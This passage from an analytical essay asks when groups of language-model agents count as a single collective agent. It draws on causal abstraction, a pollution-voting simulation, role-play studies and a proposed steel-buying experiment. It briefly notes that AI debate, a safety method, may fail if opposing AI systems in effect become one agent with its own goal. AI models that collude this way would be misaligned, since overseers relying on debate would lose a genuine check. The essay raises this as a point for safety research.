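Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that can rule out collective agency. Roughly, a group is not a non-trivial agent if none of the parts behind its decision ever adapts. The proposition has three assumptions:

- The high-level model is a strong abstraction of the low-level one.
- The translation never merges different inputs to the group's decision into one.
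- Each part that makes up the decision has a fixed rule, which stays the same however the other mechanisms are set.

Five scripts that bought steel by fixed formulas would meet the last assumption. They could react to prices, but their formulas would stay the same if, say, suppliers began to deliver late.

Merging inputs can make a collective seem to have adapted when its scripts have not changed. Suppose the scripts buy 100 tonnes when the price is low and 200 tonnes when it is very low, but the high-level model classifies both prices as "low". If very low prices become more common, the collective will seem to have started buying more at low prices.

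The paper suggests that such results could help with debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against one another. Debate may stop working if the opponents have in effect become one agent with its own goal.

The proposition does not imply that members who do adapt form a collective agent, and they may not form one even if they have exactly the same goal. In another example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so the pair can keep choosing 0. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both. The one-agent model therefore fails, though it would succeed if each agent assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to its choice.

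The same thing could happen to two steel buyers with the same sentence in their prompts. Suppose one supplier gives a small discount if both buy from it, and another gives a larger discount on the same condition. The buyers may stay with the first supplier because neither would gain by switching alone, whereas a single buyer placing both orders would switch.

### Five countries and three voting rules

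Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a one-agent model predicts groups that use different voting rules. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country decides how much to pollute, and each of its citizens gets a benefit of

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The positive numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. So people gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, and lose from everyone's.

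The researchers lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as taxes or campaigns might. They then calculated how much each country would pollute once all five had responded to one another. In the high-level model, each country was a single agent whose preferences had the same mathematical form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries'. They tested it on another 500 and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the original levels of pollution. The table gives the average errors, added up over the five countries.

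| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG (the country maximises its citizens' total benefit, and payments make honest voting worthwhile) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median (the middle vote wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked at random, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The citizens were the same under all three rules, so the aggregation rule can determine whether it is useful to treat a group as one agent. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) result is the least surprising. Adding up the citizens' benefits gives an expression in exactly the form the one-agent model uses, so a perfect fit was known in advance to be possible. There was no such guarantee for median voting, which makes that result more informative.

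The failure under a random dictator is harder to interpret. Nobody could have predicted which citizen the lottery would pick, so the large error may reflect unpredictability more than a lack of agency. If each country kept the same dictator, a one-agent model could fit perfectly, because a dictator's preferences also have the right form. But the agent it modeled would be the dictator, so a good fit doesn't resolve Roth's worry about groups whose leader makes every decision.

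The study changed what citizens wanted without replacing any of them. A newcomer might differ from the person they replaced in b and d as well as a, so a translation learned from changes in a might not work for migration.

An experimenter could also find a collective agent in almost anything if the translation is flexible enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also found perfect matches between a procedure for a language task and models with random weights, which could not do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to an older philosophical argument that implementing a computation is trivial. Jørgensen and colleagues partly guarded against the problem by testing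 their translation on new examples. For the steel buyers, an experimenter can write down in advance what will count as the collective's goal.

### Changing several things together

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) studied groups of four agents that played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured an outcome in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody tries to prevent it. The factorial experiment tested every combination of whether the prompts described each role's motives and whether the agents could see the payoffs. The table shows how often groups running on Qwen2.5-32B reached the polluting outcome in those 12 scenarios.

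| | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Motives described | About 0% | About 0% |
| Motives not described | About 0% | 90% |

An experimenter who only removed the descriptions, or only showed the payoffs, would have concluded that the group robustly avoids pollution. Making both changes together broke this pattern. The pattern also did not come from a group decision, since no agent saw what the others chose. Groups running on Llama-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach the polluting outcome under any conditions, so the model mattered as well as the prompt. All four models were small, and a stronger model might respond more to the payoffs.

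### A test for the steel buyers

The steel buyers could take part in a similar experiment, with their own decision as one of the factors. Suppose the operator no longer specifies how much steel to keep. The agents discuss this and agree on two possible targets, two months' stock and four months' stock. Under the collective's rules, a random draw decides between them and the log records the result. The agents then buy steel in a simulated market for a year, and the experimenter measures the average stock.

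The draw is there to keep the target independent of the instruction and the agents' opinions. If the agents voted instead, a cautious instruction might lead them to adopt the four-month target and also to buy more steel, even if the target itself had no effect.

The experimenter varies four things:

- *The model* is A or B.
- *The shared instruction* is "avoid running out of steel" or "avoid tying up money in stock".
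- *The group* has five agents or fifteen.
- *The adopted target* is two months or four.

This makes 16 combinations. To change the target while keeping the members fixed, the experimenter saves a copy of the collective just before the draw and runs it once with each result, which would be impossible with a board of directors. Changing the target also changes the log entry and whatever else realizes the target. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, however, Woodward (2022) argues that any intervention on a higher-level variable has to change its realizer and that this should not count as confounding.

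Identical members can hold different positions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with the same model and prompt could settle on opposite opinions depending on their history, though only with some models and topics.

Two dissimilar models may be hard to find. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more errors.

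The experimenter should check how much steel each model keeps when the instruction is neutral and there is no target. This check must use groups, because Ashery and colleagues found that models with similar individual answers can lead a population to different outcomes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also reports that interaction can amplify agents' individual biases, override them or create new ones. The effect of group size was non-linear and depended on the model, so testing only two sizes may miss effects that appear with eight agents or fifty. The larger group also needs a bigger computing budget so that each agent can think as much as before.

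If only one of the three explanations were correct, we would expect the following results.

| Change | The agents follow the shared instruction | The agents follow their model's habits | The collective acts on its adopted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B replaces model A | Same stock | Different stock | Same stock |
| New shared instruction | Different stock | Same stock | Same stock |
| Fifteen agents, not five | Same stock | Same stock, or closer to the model's habit | Same stock |
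| New target, same members | Same stock | Same stock | Different stock |

The predictions about models assume that A and B have different habits. If they had the same habit, changing the model would leave the stock the same under all three explanations.

The last column is an example of what Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, calls conditional irrelevance. An engineer who knows the pressure, density, velocity and viscosity of water can usually predict its flow without tracking the molecules. The molecules determine those quantities, but once the quantities are fixed, further differences among the molecules don't affect the flow. Likewise, if the agents voted on the target, their opinions could change it. But if the target is what explains the stock, then once the target is fixed, it should not matter which model the agents run on, what the operator told them or how many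 of them there are.

### What the results could show

Language models' outputs are partly random, so each combination needs several runs. Twenty runs of each combination would give 160 runs with each target. If the stock typically varied by half a month between runs of the same combination, the estimated effect of the target would have a standard error of about 0.06 months. The experimenter should count runs rather than agents, because agents in the same run influence one another.

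If only the target made a difference, this would be good evidence that the collective's decision caused it to keep the stock it did. The relation would also be realization-insensitive across the two models, instructions and group sizes. But the individual agents' outputs could still be causes too, since they would still pass Woodward's test for causation, and a third model might give a different result.

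If only the instruction mattered, the draw made no difference. The collective might still be an agent, since it might be pursuing the operator's aim in an organised way, as a subsidiary pursues its parent company's. If only the model mattered, we would learn very little about the group from the goal's survival under a similar model. If none of the experiment's four factors mattered, something else, such as the size of the warehouse, may be determining the stock level.

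A mixed result seems more likely than any of these. Suppose the average stock, in months, turns out as follows for both group sizes.

| Model | Shared instruction | Two-month target | Four-month target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Avoid tying up money | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| A | Avoid running out | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| B | Avoid tying up money | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | Avoid running out | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Under model A, the agents follow the four-month target and largely ignore the instruction to avoid running out, and under model B they do the reverse. The averages are misleading because they don't show this difference. On average, the target and the instruction each add one month of stock, and the average stock is almost the same for both models, at 3.1 months with A and 3.0 with B.

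Suppose an operator's collective has both the four-month target and the instruction to avoid running out. When the operator switches from model A to model B, the instruction replaces the target as the cause of the high stock. The stock only goes from 4.1 months to 4.0, so the operator might report that the collective's goal had survived. The operator would discover the new cause only by changing the target or the instruction under B.

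Woodward treats this kind of independence from the lower level as a matter of degree. If the target always changed the stock by about 1.8 months and the choice of model changed it by 0.2, it would be reasonable to call the target the main explanation, even though the model would not be completely irrelevant.

### Is the log just another instruction?

Once the log contains a four-month target, every agent reads it, just as every agent reads the operator's sentence, so a sceptic could say that the experiment has only compared two shared instructions.

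One test is to give the same target to agents who cannot communicate and have each buy a share of the steel. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), a study of how agents come to behave differently without assigned roles, included a similar control in which agents worked in isolation. If the isolated buyers kept the same stock as the collective, the target would be influencing each agent separately, and their interaction would add little to the result.

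The target could still be the group's. The company's managers also followed a written resolution, each in their own office. As with the court's published ruling, the test is whether the text would lose its effect if the group changed its mind. So the experimenter could tell one agent that a port strike is likely and let the collective reconsider its target. If the agents replace the target in the log and their orders follow the new one, the collective controls the text. If they keep following the old target until the operator deletes it, the text works like the operator's instruction, even though the collective originally chose it.

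A shared instruction can help turn a collection of agents into an organised group, so it does not always compete with the group's own decision as a cause. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of agents played a guessing game without direct communication. Groups with ordinary prompts showed little coordination. When each agent had its own persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do, the agents' choices complemented one another in pursuit of the goal.

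An instruction to follow whatever target the collective has adopted resembles a company's charter, whereas "avoid running out of steel" resembles an order from the owner. The experimenter should keep the first instruction the same in every run, as we kept majority rule the same for the court of nine judges.

### Pursuing a target or repeating an order

The stock could follow the target in every run without the collective pursuing it flexibly. The agents might work out a monthly order at the start of the year and then repeat it. To rule this out, the experimenter has to test situational robustness by changing the circumstances after the collective has adopted its target.

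Suppose the plant uses 100 tonnes of steel a month. A collective with a target of four months' supply keeps 400 tonnes in stock and orders 100 tonnes a month. Then the plant starts to use 200 tonnes a month. If the collective is pursuing its target, it will build its stock up to 800 tonnes. If it is only repeating its usual order, its stock will fall by 100 tonnes a month and run out after four months.

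This is close to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm, which would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive, with a rock that happens to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as anything designed to do so, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

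The firm adapts only if it knows about its customers, so someone has to tell the steel buyers that the plant is using more steel. The experimenter could tell just one agent and vary which one. If the collective adapts no matter which agent hears the news, its members are passing on information and using it together. If it adapts only when the coordinator hears, the coordinator's judgment may be enough to explain the change.

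Changes that are irrelevant to the goal, such as listing the suppliers in another order, should make no difference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of this kind on a single agent navigating a grid. The agent's behaviour varied with task difficulty and was robust to irrelevant changes in the grid, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals biased it. The steel buyers could make a similar mistake if the log still contained a target they had since replaced.
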